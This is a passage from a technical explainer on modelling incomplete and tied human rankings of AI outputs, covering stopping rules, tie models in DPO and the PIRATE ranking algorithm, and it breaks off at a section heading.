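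### When stopping depends on the outputs left

In another constructed example, all raters record a first choice. Raters who would put B second always record it, but those who would put C or D second stop after their first choice half the time because neither seems worth recording. Among raters who put A first, the true second choices are B for 50%, C for 25% and D for 25%.

| After A in first place | True share | Share in the file | Share of recorded second choices |
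|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| C | 25% | 12.5% | 17% |
| D | 25% | 12.5% | 17% |
| Stopped | – | 25% | – |

B now seems four times as good as C, although its weight is only twice as large. More data would not correct this, because new raters would leave out C and D in the same way. The top-*k* formula gives biased scores here, so the analyst needs either a model of when raters stop ranking or a method that works without one.

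The file does contain a warning sign, because first choices favour B over C by two to one and second choices after A favour B by four to one, whereas Plackett-Luce predicts the same odds at every step. But raters who were more decisive about second choices could produce the same mismatch. Other reasons for stopping may produce different patterns, for instance when raters stop because the remaining outputs are nearly tied or when the chance of a missing comparison depends on the outputs' true ranks.

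A hidden difference between raters can have the same effect even if nobody stops because of the outputs themselves. Suppose all raters put A first and B second. Half are experts, who prefer C to D 80% of the time, and half are novices, who prefer C only 20% of the time, so raters overall are evenly split. If 80% of experts but only 20% of novices go on to compare C with D, C wins 68% of the recorded comparisons. If each rater's group is labeled, an analyst can estimate the two rates separately and average them to get the correct 50%. Without the labels, the missing comparisons are not missing at random, because raters who stop are more likely to be novices and would probably have preferred D.

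### Models that include the stopping point

A model without the stopping term can estimate scores but cannot predict how long a list will be. *Statistical Models of Top-k Partial Orders* (Awadelkarim and Ugander, 2024) presents two families of models that cover both the order and the length. They were developed for simulation, because researchers who study school admissions or elections often need realistic artificial rankings. These researchers have tended to generate complete rankings and then cut them to a length chosen separately.

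Composite models formalise that approach by combining a model of list length with a Plackett-Luce model of order. In the independent version, length and order are unrelated, so their probabilities multiply. If 30% of lists contain two outputs and the Plackett-Luce probability of A first and B second is 0.25, "A, B, stop" has probability 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. The two models share no parameters, so the scores are exactly those from the top-*k* formula.

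The conditionally independent version lets both the length and the order of a ranking depend on known facts about the person. It could handle the experts and novices above if the data identified them. The length-dependent version fits separate scores to people who ranked one item, people who ranked two, and so on, up to a final group for all longer lists. Since some groups may be small, the method can add a penalty that keeps the scores of neighbouring groups similar.

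If preferences differ by list length, a single set of scores is misleading, because everyone contributes a first choice but only people with long lists contribute a fifth. Separate scores for each list length avoid this, but they rely on the Plackett-Luce formula to fill in the missing choices. For people who gave only a first choice, the formula assumes that the same weights would apply to their second, and their lists contain no second choices to check this against.

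Augmented models treat stopping as one more option. At each step, the person chooses among the remaining items and an extra item called END, and choosing END finishes the list. Awadelkarim and Ugander took the idea from models of shoppers who may decide to buy nothing. In the basic version, END has one fixed weight. If END has weight 2 in the running example, the total weight at the start is 10. After the rater picks A it is 6, and after B it is 4, so

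$$P(\text{A, B, stop})=\frac{4}{10}\times\frac{2}{6}\times\frac{2}{4}\approx0.067$$

One rater in five would choose END at once and give no list. The more good outputs a rater has placed, the more likely they are to stop. Half of raters choose END after placing A and B, but only a quarter do after placing C and D, because A and B are still available.

Two extensions make END more flexible. The position-dependent version gives END a different weight at each step, so stopping can be rare after one item but common after three. The stratified version gives END and every item different weights at each step, up to some limit. An item can then be popular as a first choice but unpopular as a second, which ordinary Plackett-Luce scores don't allow.

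Duchin and Tapp instead let the chance of stopping depend on the last candidate named. Their model estimates this chance as the share of ballots mentioning that candidate that end with that candidate, and it estimates the chance of each possible next candidate in the same way. Under this rule, stopping depends only on the recorded part of the ballot, so an analyst who wanted only to estimate scores could ignore the stopping rule.

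### Why END can be left out

In the basic END model, stopping is plainly related to quality. Yet an analyst who leaves out the END term still gets consistent scores.

The probability of "A, B, stop" again splits into two factors:

$$0.067\approx\underbrace{\frac48\times\frac24}_{\text{A, then B}}\times\underbrace{\frac{8}{10}\times\frac46\times\frac24}_{\text{go on, go on, stop}}$$

The first factor is the usual top-2 probability of 0.25. The second, about 0.267, is the chance that the rater goes on twice and then stops. This second factor depends on the outputs' weights, so the parameters are not distinct, and one of Rubin's two conditions fails. But the factor is the same whether the rater prefers C to D or D to C, so the data are still missing at random.

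At the first step, raters choose A with probability 4/10, B with 2/10, C and D with 1/10 each, and END with 2/10. Among those who choose an output, A gets 4/8 and B gets 2/8, as if END did not exist. The same is true at every later step, because including END lowers the probability of each remaining output by the same factor, which leaves their relative odds unchanged.

*On missing label patterns in semi-supervised learning* (Ahfock and McLachlan, 2019) explains that when experts have labelled only part of the data, an analysis can ignore the process that determines which labels are missing and still be valid, provided the labels are missing at random. If that process shares parameters with the model of the data, ignoring it makes the analysis less efficient.

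Ignoring the missing part loses the information in the stopping rates. In the example, a third of the raters who put A first stop there, compared with a quarter of those who put B first and 22% of those who put C or D first. An analyst could tell from these rates alone that A is the best output, because raters stop most often when the remaining outputs are least attractive. In the simplest case, with two outputs and END all equal in weight, leaving out END discards a fifth of the Fisher information about the difference between the two outputs, so the analyst would need 25% more rankings to make up for it.

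END could also serve as a common reference point across prompts. Scores from comparisons are only relative, so they can't show whether the best output for a prompt is good or merely better than three bad ones. If END has the same weight for every prompt, an output's score relative to END shows how likely raters are to find it worth ranking. This works only if raters apply the same standard to every prompt, and they may not if some prompts are more tiring than others.

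Stopping is ignorable here even though raters in this model stop because nothing left seems good enough. This follows from a special property of the Gumbel noise behind Plackett-Luce. Suppose raters have a noisy liking for END, as they do for each output, and list every output they like more than END. With Gumbel noise, how much a rater likes the best remaining output is independent of which output it is, so a decision to stop gives no information about the order of the rest.

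This would no longer be true if the noise were normally distributed. When some output clears the bar, it would more often be the one with the higher score, and the recorded choices would exaggerate its lead. Stopping would then depend on the order of the remaining outputs, as it does when raters stop half the time before C or D. So the END model gives an analyst good reason to ignore stopping only to the extent that Plackett-Luce describes the raters well.

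### What happened in San Francisco

Awadelkarim and Ugander tested their models on rankings from San Francisco elections and from families' applications for public kindergarten places, not on rankings of AI outputs.

| Data | Lists | Options | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, District 8, 2018 | 33,394 | 3 | 2.04 |
| Mayor, 2018 | 253,866 | 8 | 2.52 |
| Supervisor, District 5, 2019 | 23,698 | 4 | 2.06 |
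| District attorney, 2019 | 193,492 | 4 | 2.32 |
| Mayor, 2019 | 178,924 | 7 | 2.58 |
| Kindergarten, 2017–18 | 3,503 | 152 | 9.28 |
| Kindergarten, 2018–19 | 3,544 | 152 | 9.97 |

They trained each model on four-fifths of the lists and measured the probability it assigned to the remaining fifth, rotating the parts so that every list was tested once. The basic END model fit worst. The conditionally independent composite model was next worst, though they tried it only on the school data because the ballots came with no information about the voters. They attribute its poor fit to its assumption that list lengths follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, which did not match the actual lengths. Of the other four models, the stratified END model fit the election data best, and all four did about equally well on the school data.

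Awadelkarim and Ugander then generated 100 artificial datasets from each model and compared the list lengths with the real ones, using one election and one school year as examples. The composite models reliably reproduced the lengths, as expected, because they estimate length directly. The position-dependent END model did as well or better. The basic END model produced lists that were too short, because its single weight had to be high to account for the voters who stopped early. In the 2018 mayoral election, the limit of three would have made this worse, because the weight also had to account for voters who ran out of space.

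A good fit to held-out lists did not guarantee realistic lengths. The stratified END model generated full-length lists for the election, and lists that were too long and too varied for the schools. The election result is hard to reconcile with the model's good fit to the elections, because a model that makes the real lists probable should also tend to generate lists like them. For the schools, Awadelkarim and Ugander suggest that once a simulated list grows past one school, the most common length, other schools remain more attractive than END and the list keeps growing.

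When the artificial school applications were also run through the district's 2023 assignment rules, the length-dependent composite model and the stratified END model came closest to the results from real applications. The independent composite and position-dependent END models gave too few children one of their top choices, probably because these simpler models make families' tastes too similar, so more families compete for the same schools.

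The school results are mixed evidence on whether list length is related to preference. The independent model, which assumes no relation, fitted held-out lists about as well as the length-dependent one but predicted assignments less well. Neither test shows whether stopping was ignorable, because the held-out lists also end where the families stopped, and models that make the same predictions for every recorded choice can still make different predictions for the missing ones.

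It is also unclear whether the school lists are stopped rankings. Families may end a list because researching more schools takes time, or because they overestimate their chances of getting a place. With 152 programmes available, families probably didn't know about many of the ones they left out, which makes those programmes more like skipped outputs than low-ranked ones. A rater with four AI outputs on the screen has less reason to leave any unread, but might still do so if the outputs are long.

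Duchin and Tapp came closer to testing predictions about the missing part. In each of 282 Scottish elections with seven candidates, they trained models on ballots with at most four names, used the models to generate complete ballots, and compared these with the complete ballots that other voters had cast. As a baseline, they completed real short ballots by adding the missing candidates in random order. Only their own model, which learns which candidates tend to follow one another, beat this baseline. Models based on each candidate's usual position or on head-to-head results did worse. Short ballots therefore contain some information about the order of the candidates lower down. But the voters who completed their ballots were not the ones who had stopped early, so even a perfect match would not show how those who stopped would have ranked the remaining candidates.

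## What if raters stop because they are unsure?

Raters who don't answer when they are unsure mostly leave out close comparisons. A model fitted only to their answers will usually put two outputs in the right order but exaggerate the gap between them. If raters are more likely to answer when they prefer one output than when they prefer the other, the model can also get the order wrong.

### A threshold for answering

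Suppose a rater compares outputs *i* and *j*, whose scores differ by $d=r_i-r_j$. The rater perceives this difference plus random noise. They pick *i* if the perceived difference is above a threshold *c*, pick *j* if it is below −*c*, and otherwise give no answer. In a stopped ranking, the last case describes a rater who has placed A and B but can't separate C from D.

If the noise follows the logistic distribution, which is the one behind Bradley-Terry, the rater names *i* with probability

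$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-c)}}=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{c}e^{r_j}}$$

The probability of *j* winning has the same form with *i* and *j* swapped. Whatever remains is the chance of no answer:

$$P(\text{no answer})=\frac{(e^{2c}-1)\,e^{r_i}e^{r_j}}{(e^{r_i}+e^{c}e^{r_j})(e^{r_j}+e^{c}e^{r_i})}$$

If we count each silence as a tie, this is the model that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967. They reasoned that some judges cannot perceive small differences, according to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. The model reduces to Bradley-Terry when the threshold is zero. With a threshold of 1, equally good outputs tie 46% of the time.

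With a true score gap of 1 and a threshold of 1, the better output would win 73.1% of comparisons if raters had to answer every time. When they can stay silent, the better output wins 50.0%, the worse one wins 11.9%, and 38.1% go unanswered. The better output therefore wins 80.7% of the answered comparisons, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to those answers gives a gap of 1.43 instead of 1. In the unanswered comparisons, raters would have picked the better output only 61% of the time, so these comparisons are missing not at random.

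The order of the pair survives because the threshold is the same on both sides. The chance of naming *i* depends on *d* − *c* and the chance of naming *j* on −*d* − *c*, so raters always name the higher-scoring output more often. The fitted gap is

$$\log\frac{1+e^{c+d}}{1+e^{c-d}}$$

which lies between *d* and 2*d* however high the threshold. The stretching is uneven. With a threshold of 1, very small gaps grow by 46%, while a gap of 3 grows by 30%, to 3.89, so dividing all the scores by a constant would not undo it. In RLHF, exaggerated gaps act like a smaller β. The language model moves further from the reference model than the raters' preferences justify.

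A threshold that differs between pairs can put outputs in the wrong order. Suppose A leads B by 1.3 and C by 1. Raters always answer when comparing A with B, but have a threshold of 1 when comparing A with C. The fitted leads are then 1.30 over B and 1.43 over C, so C looks worse than B even though it is better. If nobody compares B with C directly, nothing in the data conflicts with this wrong order.

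### Davidson's model of ties

Roger Davidson proposed a different model in 1970. He wanted the odds between two outputs' wins to equal the ratio of their weights, as in Bradley-Terry, and the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. With weights $w_i=e^{r_i}$, these requirements give

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j+2\nu\sqrt{w_iw_j}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\nu\sqrt{w_iw_j}}{w_i+w_j+2\nu\sqrt{w_iw_j}}$$

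where ν sets how common ties are. The table compares the two models for a true gap of 1, with ν chosen to match the tie rate above.

| | Must answer | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better output wins | 73.1% | 50.0% | 45.3% |
| Tie or no answer | – | 38.1% | 38.1% |
| Worse output wins | 26.9% | 11.9% | 16.7% |
| Better output's share of answers | 73.1% | 80.7% | 73.1% |
| Gap fitted to answers alone | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.00 |

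If Davidson's model is right, an analyst can drop the ties and still estimate the gap correctly, so the stopping is ignorable. If Rao and Kupper's model is right, dropping the ties exaggerates the gap. Comparisons of a single pair can't show which model is right, because either model can fit any split between wins, losses and ties.

Comparisons among three outputs can distinguish the Rao-Kupper model from Davidson's. Suppose raters follow the Rao-Kupper model with a threshold of 1, and A's score is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's. Davidson's model, fitted to those two pairs, predicts that A and C will tie 26% of the time, but the true rate is 22%. Its prediction for A's share of the answers that aren't ties is off by less than a point (94.6% instead of 93.9%), so the tie rate is the more useful check.

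In both models, ties become rarer as the gap grows. The arena votes described earlier hardly show this pattern, which is a reason to be cautious about applying either model to ratings of whole systems.

### When raters are quicker to name one output

In a constructed example, raters answer 60% of the comparisons between A and B, and A wins 55% of those. A looks slightly better. But suppose A would win only 20% of the unanswered comparisons. A's true win rate is then

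$$0.60\times0.55+0.40\times0.20=0.41$$

and B is the better output. This could happen if A is fluent and easy to follow, while B is a technical answer that many raters suspect is better but hesitate to endorse. Here 80% of the raters who prefer A say so, compared with 46% of those who prefer B.

The threshold model can produce exactly these numbers if the threshold is 0.34 for naming A and 1.36 for naming B, so that raters must feel a difference four times as large to name B as to name A. Neither threshold can be estimated from the answers alone, because the same 60% and 55% would appear if silent raters had the same preferences as the others. A loses its majority if it would win fewer than 42.5% of the missing comparisons, and arguing that the true figure is above or below that requires assumptions about the silent raters.

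### What the silence may mean

So far, "unsure" has meant that two outputs seemed about equally good to the rater. Raters can also be unsure for other reasons, and what we can infer about the missing order of C and D depends on the reason.

| Reason for stopping | Missing order | Effect of dropping the comparison | Effect of recording a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | slight lean, more often to the better output | exaggerates the gap | about right |
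| Can't compare | depends on how the rater weighs different strengths | unclear | makes them look interchangeable |
| Doesn't know enough | could be a large gap either way | harmless if knowledge is unrelated to preference | shrinks the gap |
| Tired | same as for raters who continued, if tiredness is unrelated to preference | harmless | shrinks the gap |

It can be hard to tell whether a rater finds two outputs nearly equal or can't compare them. Suppose C is accurate but curt, and D is kind but vague. If the rater finds them nearly equal, a small improvement to C should make the rater prefer it. A rater who can't weigh accuracy against kindness will probably still be unsure after that improvement. This rater would choose if forced to, but might choose differently the next day, so it isn't clear that there is a definite latent order to recover.

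Lack of knowledge is more dangerous. Two outputs might recommend different doses of a drug, one of them harmful, and the rater might have no idea which is right. Making the rater choose would produce an order, but it would be a guess, and the developer presumably wants the order an informed rater would give.

Tiredness is harder to ignore when some outputs are long, because long outputs tire raters and may also be better or worse than short ones. An analyst can at least account for length, since the data file usually includes the outputs.

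The right way to handle unanswered comparisons can therefore depend on why raters didn't answer. Suppose the true gap between two outputs is 2 and half of the raters don't answer, for reasons unrelated to either output. The better output wins 88% of the answered comparisons, so dropping the unanswered ones gives the correct gap of 2. Fitting a Rao-Kupper model to this pair counts the unanswered comparisons as ties, which pulls the estimated gap down to 1.26. That downward correction is only appropriate when raters skip a comparison because the outputs are close, since dropping the unanswered comparisons would then exaggerate the gap.

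*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) studies a similar ambiguity in why people stop looking through search results. In its model, a user opens results one at a time, with a small penalty for each, and can stop at any point and take the best result so far or an alternative outside the list. Each result also changes the user's estimate of how good the rest of the page is. A user stops after the first result for one of three reasons. They trusted the search engine and never planned to look further ("trust"), found the first result good enough ("commit"), or found it so poor that the rest of the page seemed hopeless ("cut losses"). A mediocre first result is more likely to keep the user looking.

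All three leave the same record, so more such records can't separate them. A later purchase helps, since it shows that the user took something from the list. Similarly, a rater who stops after naming A could be asked whether A is actually good.

Ma also finds that stopping points can be useful data. On logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu, a model trained on how far users looked produced rankings that matched expert judgments better than those of comparable models trained on clicks. Raters are only loosely comparable to search users, because they usually have every output on the screen. The comparison would be closer if an interface showed outputs one at a time, sorted by a reward model. Ma's model predicts that better sorting makes people stop sooner, leaving less data for finding and fixing mistakes lower in the ranking.

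### Are lower ranks noisier?

A rater who keeps ranking may become less reliable further down the list. Picking the best of nine outputs may be easy, while ordering the sixth and seventh may be close to guesswork. Econometricians encountered this problem in surveys that asked consumers to rank products. *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* (Hausman and Ruud, 1987) develops tests of whether top-ranked and bottom-ranked choices fit the same model, and methods that allow the amount of noise to differ between them.

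Extra noise makes score gaps look smaller. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that when noise varies between prompts, binary choices reveal only the score gap divided by the noise. The same reasoning applies when noise varies between ranks. If the noise doubles further down the list, a gap of 1 there looks like a gap of 0.5, and the better output wins 62% of comparisons instead of 73%.

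Noisier raters may also skip fewer comparisons, so a rater who answers everything is not necessarily reliable. With a true gap of 1 and a threshold of 1, doubling the noise raises the share of answered comparisons from 62% to 77%, because more perceived differences cross the threshold by chance. The gap estimated from those answers falls from 1.43 to 0.62.

Yan and Yoo (2014) argue in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification* that the wrong statistical model can also make preferences look weaker at lower ranks, so this pattern doesn't prove that people rank carelessly. In a constructed example, raters rank three outputs of almost equal quality, and their noise is normally distributed with the same spread throughout. A Plackett-Luce fit to their second choices would give gaps only two-thirds as large as a fit to their first choices, although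 the raters were equally careful with both.

This weakens the case for discarding lower ranks. An analyst can instead estimate a separate noise level for each rank, so that later choices count less but still contribute. Having raters repeat some rankings would help show whether they are less consistent at lower ranks.

### Training on ties instead of discarding them

Developers have often discarded close comparisons. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3, whose developers dropped pairs of similar responses and trained with DPO on pairs in which one response was rated better or significantly better than the other.

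Other datasets contain no ties because raters had to choose. Whether forcing a choice distorts the fitted gap depends on what raters do when they are unsure. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) assumes that raters who would have called a tie pick at random. In the running example with a gap and threshold of 1, the better output would then win 69.0% of the comparisons, and the fitted gap would shrink to 0.80. If raters follow their slight leanings instead, the fitted gap is 1, which is correct.

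Liu and colleagues correct for random choices by solving for the true gap during training. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences from Anthropic. The correction raised a very small model's accuracy on held-out pairs from 53% to 60%. With a larger model, outputs from corrected training beat those from ordinary DPO in 56% of decided comparisons judged by Llama 3 and 54% of those judged by Qwen2. The setting they used assumes that equally good outputs tie two-thirds of the time. But the same two judges found ties in only about 0.5% and 2% of pairs in the data, so the correction may have helped for some other reason.

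DPO can use recorded ties directly. The developer replaces the Bradley-Terry probability with one of the two tie models, and the loss for each tied pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of a tie. Training on a tie then moves the two scores closer together. With a Rao-Kupper threshold of 1 and a current score gap of 2, a tie narrows the gap with a gradient of size 0.68, while a win for the leading output widens it with a gradient of size 0.27. On average, the gradients cancel when the fitted gap and threshold match the raters'.

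Chen and colleagues tried both models on translation and summarisation. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They treated the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the results worse. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson variants, trained with the same ties, performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model.

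They also learned to recognise ties. On held-out pairs of Chinese-English translations, half of which were ties, a Rao-Kupper rule classified 60% correctly using ordinary DPO's scores and 73% after Rao-Kupper training. The improvement was on ties, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. Davidson's version scored 74% under its own rule, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer one model over the other.

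In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) also built the Rao-Kupper model into DPO. They treated outputs as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same quality score, and varied the share of ties in 20,000 training pairs. The table shows average scores on six benchmarks of language understanding and reasoning.

| Share of ties | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, TODO | Llama 3-8B, DPO | Llama 3-8B, TODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
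| 0% | 66.2 | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| 10% | 70.6 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| 20% | 70.8 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| 30% | 65.6 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 71.1 |

TODO beat DPO in every row, but its biggest lead came when there were no ties. Without ties, TODO differs from DPO only in requiring the winner to lead by a margin, so learning from ties can't explain that lead. With 30% ties, Mistral trained with TODO scored below its 69.3 from before preference training. Llama's scores barely changed.

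A smaller test on human votes from Chatbot Arena gives more direct support, because people had called the ties. When ties made up 17% of the training data, TODO's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 76.8% to 78.5%, while DPO's fell from 77.5% to 76.3%. This is a modest gain for one model on one dataset. *Reward Lightning* (2026) has since extended tie-aware losses beyond text, using one in a reward model for generated video to stop it from giving tied videos very different scores.

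Ties can also make a model less sensitive to features that shouldn't matter. If longer answers usually win because they contain more information, DPO may learn to favour length itself. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) add pairs of equally good outputs that differ in such features and pick the winner of each pair at random. DPO can train on these pairs without a new loss. Any preference based on the irrelevant features is wrong for half of the added pairs, so the loss penalises it.

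For simple models, training on ties provably limits how much influence irrelevant features keep. If a quarter of the training pairs are ties, and the irrelevant features have five times the variance in ties that they have in ordinary pairs, at most 37.5% of that influence remains. An experiment also tested a language model on invented hotels, where details such as lobby size correlated with quality in training but had no effect on it. When the test reversed that correlation, adding ties raised accuracy from 64.2% to 86.7%. Accuracy on hotels like those in training stayed at 92%.

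*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) chooses the ties on which a model trained without ties shows the strongest preference, since that preference must be mistaken if the outputs are equal. On a similar hotel task, training on 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy under the reversed pattern, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, where the model had to prefer safe answers regardless of how many emojis they contained, accuracy was 68.4% with chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones. The method depends on knowing that the outputs really are equal. If a rater called a tie because they didn't know which output was better, the model's strong preference might be correct, and the method would select that pair and train the model against that preference.

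Ties made little difference in *RENEW* (2026), which uses comparisons between predictions to train models to predict what happens in simple simulated games. Results changed only slightly when tied pairs were included with a target of 50% instead of left out, and the direction of the change varied between games. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) find that close pairs can destabilise training with a preference loss but are still useful for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate an output. A good output can be worth imitating even if nobody is sure that it was the better of the two. Their method, MixDPO, uses close pairs for fine-tuning and applies the preference loss only to clear ones.

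## Can the true order be learned when missing comparisons depend on rank?

The true order can often be learned. If whether a comparison is missing depends only on the outputs' positions in the latent ranking, and not on which outputs hold those positions, the better of two outputs usually still wins most of the comparisons that remain. With enough data, an analyst can then recover the order, although estimates of how much better one output is than another may be badly wrong.

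### When a file keeps only some ranks

In a constructed example, raters rank outputs A, B and C, whose weights in the Plackett-Luce model are 4, 2 and 1. The interface stores each rater's top two in order and drops the third, so the entry "A, B" doesn't show where C ranked, or even whether the rater saw it. The table gives the odds an analyst would get by counting wins in this file, and in files that keep other ranks.

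| Ranks kept | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| First and second | 1.67 | 2 | 1.2 |
| First and third | 3.33 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Second and third | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The outputs are in the same order in every row. Keeping the top two shrinks the gaps between them because C appears in the file only when it has beaten A or B. The file includes the comparison between A and C 24% of the time when a rater prefers A, but 48% of the time when the rater prefers C. Keeping first and third place exaggerates the gaps. Keeping the last two places gives the correct odds, because in the Plackett-Luce model the final choice between two outputs has the same odds as any other choice between them.

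When a file keeps the top two, the odds of *i* over *j* are

$$\frac{S-w_j}{S-w_i}$$

where *S* is the total weight of all the outputs. For A over B, this is (7 − 2)/(7 − 4) = 1.67. The distortion gets worse with longer rankings. If one of nine outputs has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1, its recorded odds against each of them are 1.125 instead of 2. Checking how well a Bradley-Terry model fits wouldn't reveal the problem, since weights of 10, 6 and 5 match the distorted odds for A, B and C exactly. The remedy is to record which outputs the rater saw. "A, B" then becomes a top-2 ranking, and the top-*k* formula recovers the weights of 4, 2 and 1.

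*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* introduced the term rank-dependent coarsening for this kind of process, which randomly selects a set of ranks and records only the outputs that hold them, in order. If every pair of ranks is equally likely, this is the same as picking a random pair of outputs, and the pairwise odds are correct. Any other way of picking pairs can bias the odds, but the paper proves that under Plackett-Luce it never reverses which output is favored.

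The proof pairs each ranking with the one formed by swapping two outputs. For example, the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 0.38, and its partner B, A, C has a probability of 0.23. A rule that depends only on ranks either keeps the comparison of A with B in both rankings or drops it from both. The more probable ranking in each pair puts A ahead of B, so A wins more of the recorded comparisons.

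When rankings don't follow a Plackett-Luce model, the true order can be lost. In an example from the paper, 80% of rankings are A, B, C, another 10% are B, C, A and 10% are C, B, A. If only second and third place are recorded, A appears only when it comes last, so it loses every recorded comparison even though it comes first in 80% of the rankings. An output that most raters love and a few hate could produce this pattern.

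An analyst also needs a way to combine the pairs into one order. Copeland's method ranks each output by the number of opponents it beats in more than half of their comparisons. The feedback arc set method searches for the order that contradicts the fewest recorded comparisons. With enough data, both find the true order under Plackett-Luce, regardless of which pairs of ranks the file includes. The paper's simulations with three to seven items suggested that most other methods, including a Bradley-Terry fit, would too, but the paper left proving this as an open problem.

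Even when the true order can still be learned, gaps that depend on rank make it harder to learn. In the simulations, learning the order took the most data when the data included only two neighbouring ranks. In a test on 5,000 people's rankings of ten types of sushi, keeping one random pair of items per person gave results closer to those from full rankings than keeping the items at the same two ranks for everyone.

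### Positional censoring

Migali and colleagues allow more complicated gaps in a framework called positional censoring, where a pattern specifies which pairs of ranks have a recorded comparison. For a top-2 ranking of four outputs, the pattern includes every pair except third against fourth. A pattern could also cover a rater who orders their three favourites and their three least favourites, with no recorded comparison between the two groups. Patterns can vary from one ranking to the next, provided that each is drawn at random, independently of the ranking.

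The aim is to find the consensus order, the most probable complete ranking. This requires two assumptions about the raters. The first is complete consensus, which the swapping argument depends on. If A is above B in the consensus order, any ranking with A ahead of B must be more probable than the same ranking with A and B exchanged. Plackett-Luce meets this condition if all the weights differ. The usual Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less probable with each pair that is out of order, also meets it.

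A different Mallows model shows why the assumption is needed. Suppose the consensus order is A, B, C, and each output in the wrong place halves a ranking's probability. The ranking B, C, A has three outputs out of place and C, B, A has only two, so C, B, A is more probable even though it wrongly puts C ahead of B. If raters give only their first choice, they pick A 62.5% of the time and B and C 18.75% of the time each. A consensus order of A, C, B would give the same percentages, so first choices alone can't show which output comes second, no matter how many raters there are.

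The second assumption, full support, is that every possible ranking occurs at least occasionally. If all raters always rank A, B, C and report only their first choice, A always wins and the data contain no information about how B compares with C. Under complete consensus, raters need only sometimes produce the exact reverse of the consensus order.

### How PIRATE works

Migali and colleagues' algorithm, PIRATE (Patching Incomplete Rankings through Transitive Edges), takes the rankings collected so far and either returns the best *k* outputs in order or requests more data.

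1. For each pair of outputs, PIRATE counts how many records place each one above the other. If A is above B in *w* of the *N* records that compare them, A's share is *w*/*N*.
2. It calculates a margin of error for the pair, $\sqrt{\ln(3Tn/\delta)/N}$, where *T* is the number of rankings, *n* is the number of outputs and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong answer.
3. It draws an arrow from A to B if A's share minus the margin is greater than B's share plus the margin. Because the shares add up to 1, A's share must exceed one half by more than the margin. The arrows form a dominance graph.
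4. It adds the arrows that follow from others, a step known as taking the transitive closure. If there are arrows from A to B and from B to C, it adds one from A to C.
5. It counts the arrows leaving each output. To return the best *k*, it needs one output with *n* − 1 arrows, another with *n* − 2, and so on down to *n* − *k*. Otherwise, it asks for another ranking.

In the file that keeps only the top two of A, B and C, A's share is 62.5% against B and 66.7% against C. If the recorded shares match these expected values, PIRATE with δ = 0.05 would need about 1,600 rankings to identify A as the best output. It would need about 76,000 to identify the full order, because B and C appear together only in the 10% of rankings where A comes last, and B wins just 54.5% of those. With complete rankings, about 400 would be enough.

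The pair that is hardest to separate therefore determines the cost. Migali and colleagues measure how easy a pair is to separate by

$$c_{ij}=f_{ij}(\mu_{ij}-\mu_{ji})^2$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the fraction of rankings that compare *i* with *j*, and $\mu_{ij}$ and $\mu_{ji}$ are the two outputs' shares of those comparisons. A pair that appears in a quarter of rankings and splits 60–40 has a value of 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. The number *c*\* is the lowest value among the pairs PIRATE can't do without. For a full order, these are the neighbours in the consensus order, since no chain of other arrows can connect them. For a top-*k* list, they are the neighbours within the top *k*, plus the easiest set of arrows that links the *k*th output to everything below it.

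The expected number of rankings PIRATE needs is at most

$$\frac{128}{c^*}\ln\left(\frac{96n}{c^*\delta}\right)$$

With *c*\* = 0.01, four outputs and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 173,000 rankings. It is conservative. In the three-output example, it gives 2.3 million rankings for learning the full order, about 30 times the number calculated above.

Migali and colleagues also proved a lower bound. When *c*\* is at most 1/(6*n*³), any method with the same guarantee needs, in the worst case, at least

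$$\frac{1}{16c^*}\ln\left(\frac{1}{4\delta}\right)$$

rankings on average. They describe PIRATE as near-optimal because both bounds grow in proportion to 1/*c*\*, apart from logarithmic factors. In absolute terms the bounds are far apart. For four outputs, the lower bound applies only up to a *c*\* of about 0.0026. At that value it requires 39 rankings, while the upper bound allows about 732,000.

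A little disagreement among raters can make the true order easier to learn. Suppose the true order of three outputs is A, B, C, raters follow the Mallows model, and the data keep only each rater's top two. B and C are then compared only when a rater puts A last, which rarely happens if raters agree strongly. If they agree only weakly, B and C are compared more often, but the results split almost evenly. According to the formula for $c_{ij}$, B and C are easiest to separate when raters prefer B about 74% of the time. At 91%, separating them would take roughly three times as many rankings.

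For Plackett-Luce raters whose weights differ by at most a factor of two, the theory also shows that shorter records require more rankings. Learning from first choices among *n* outputs takes about *n* times as many rankings as learning from full ones, and top-*h* rankings take about *n*/*h* times as many when *h* is small compared with *n*. PIRATE matches these rates, again ignoring logarithmic factors, and does not need the type of record to be specified.

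### Two simulations

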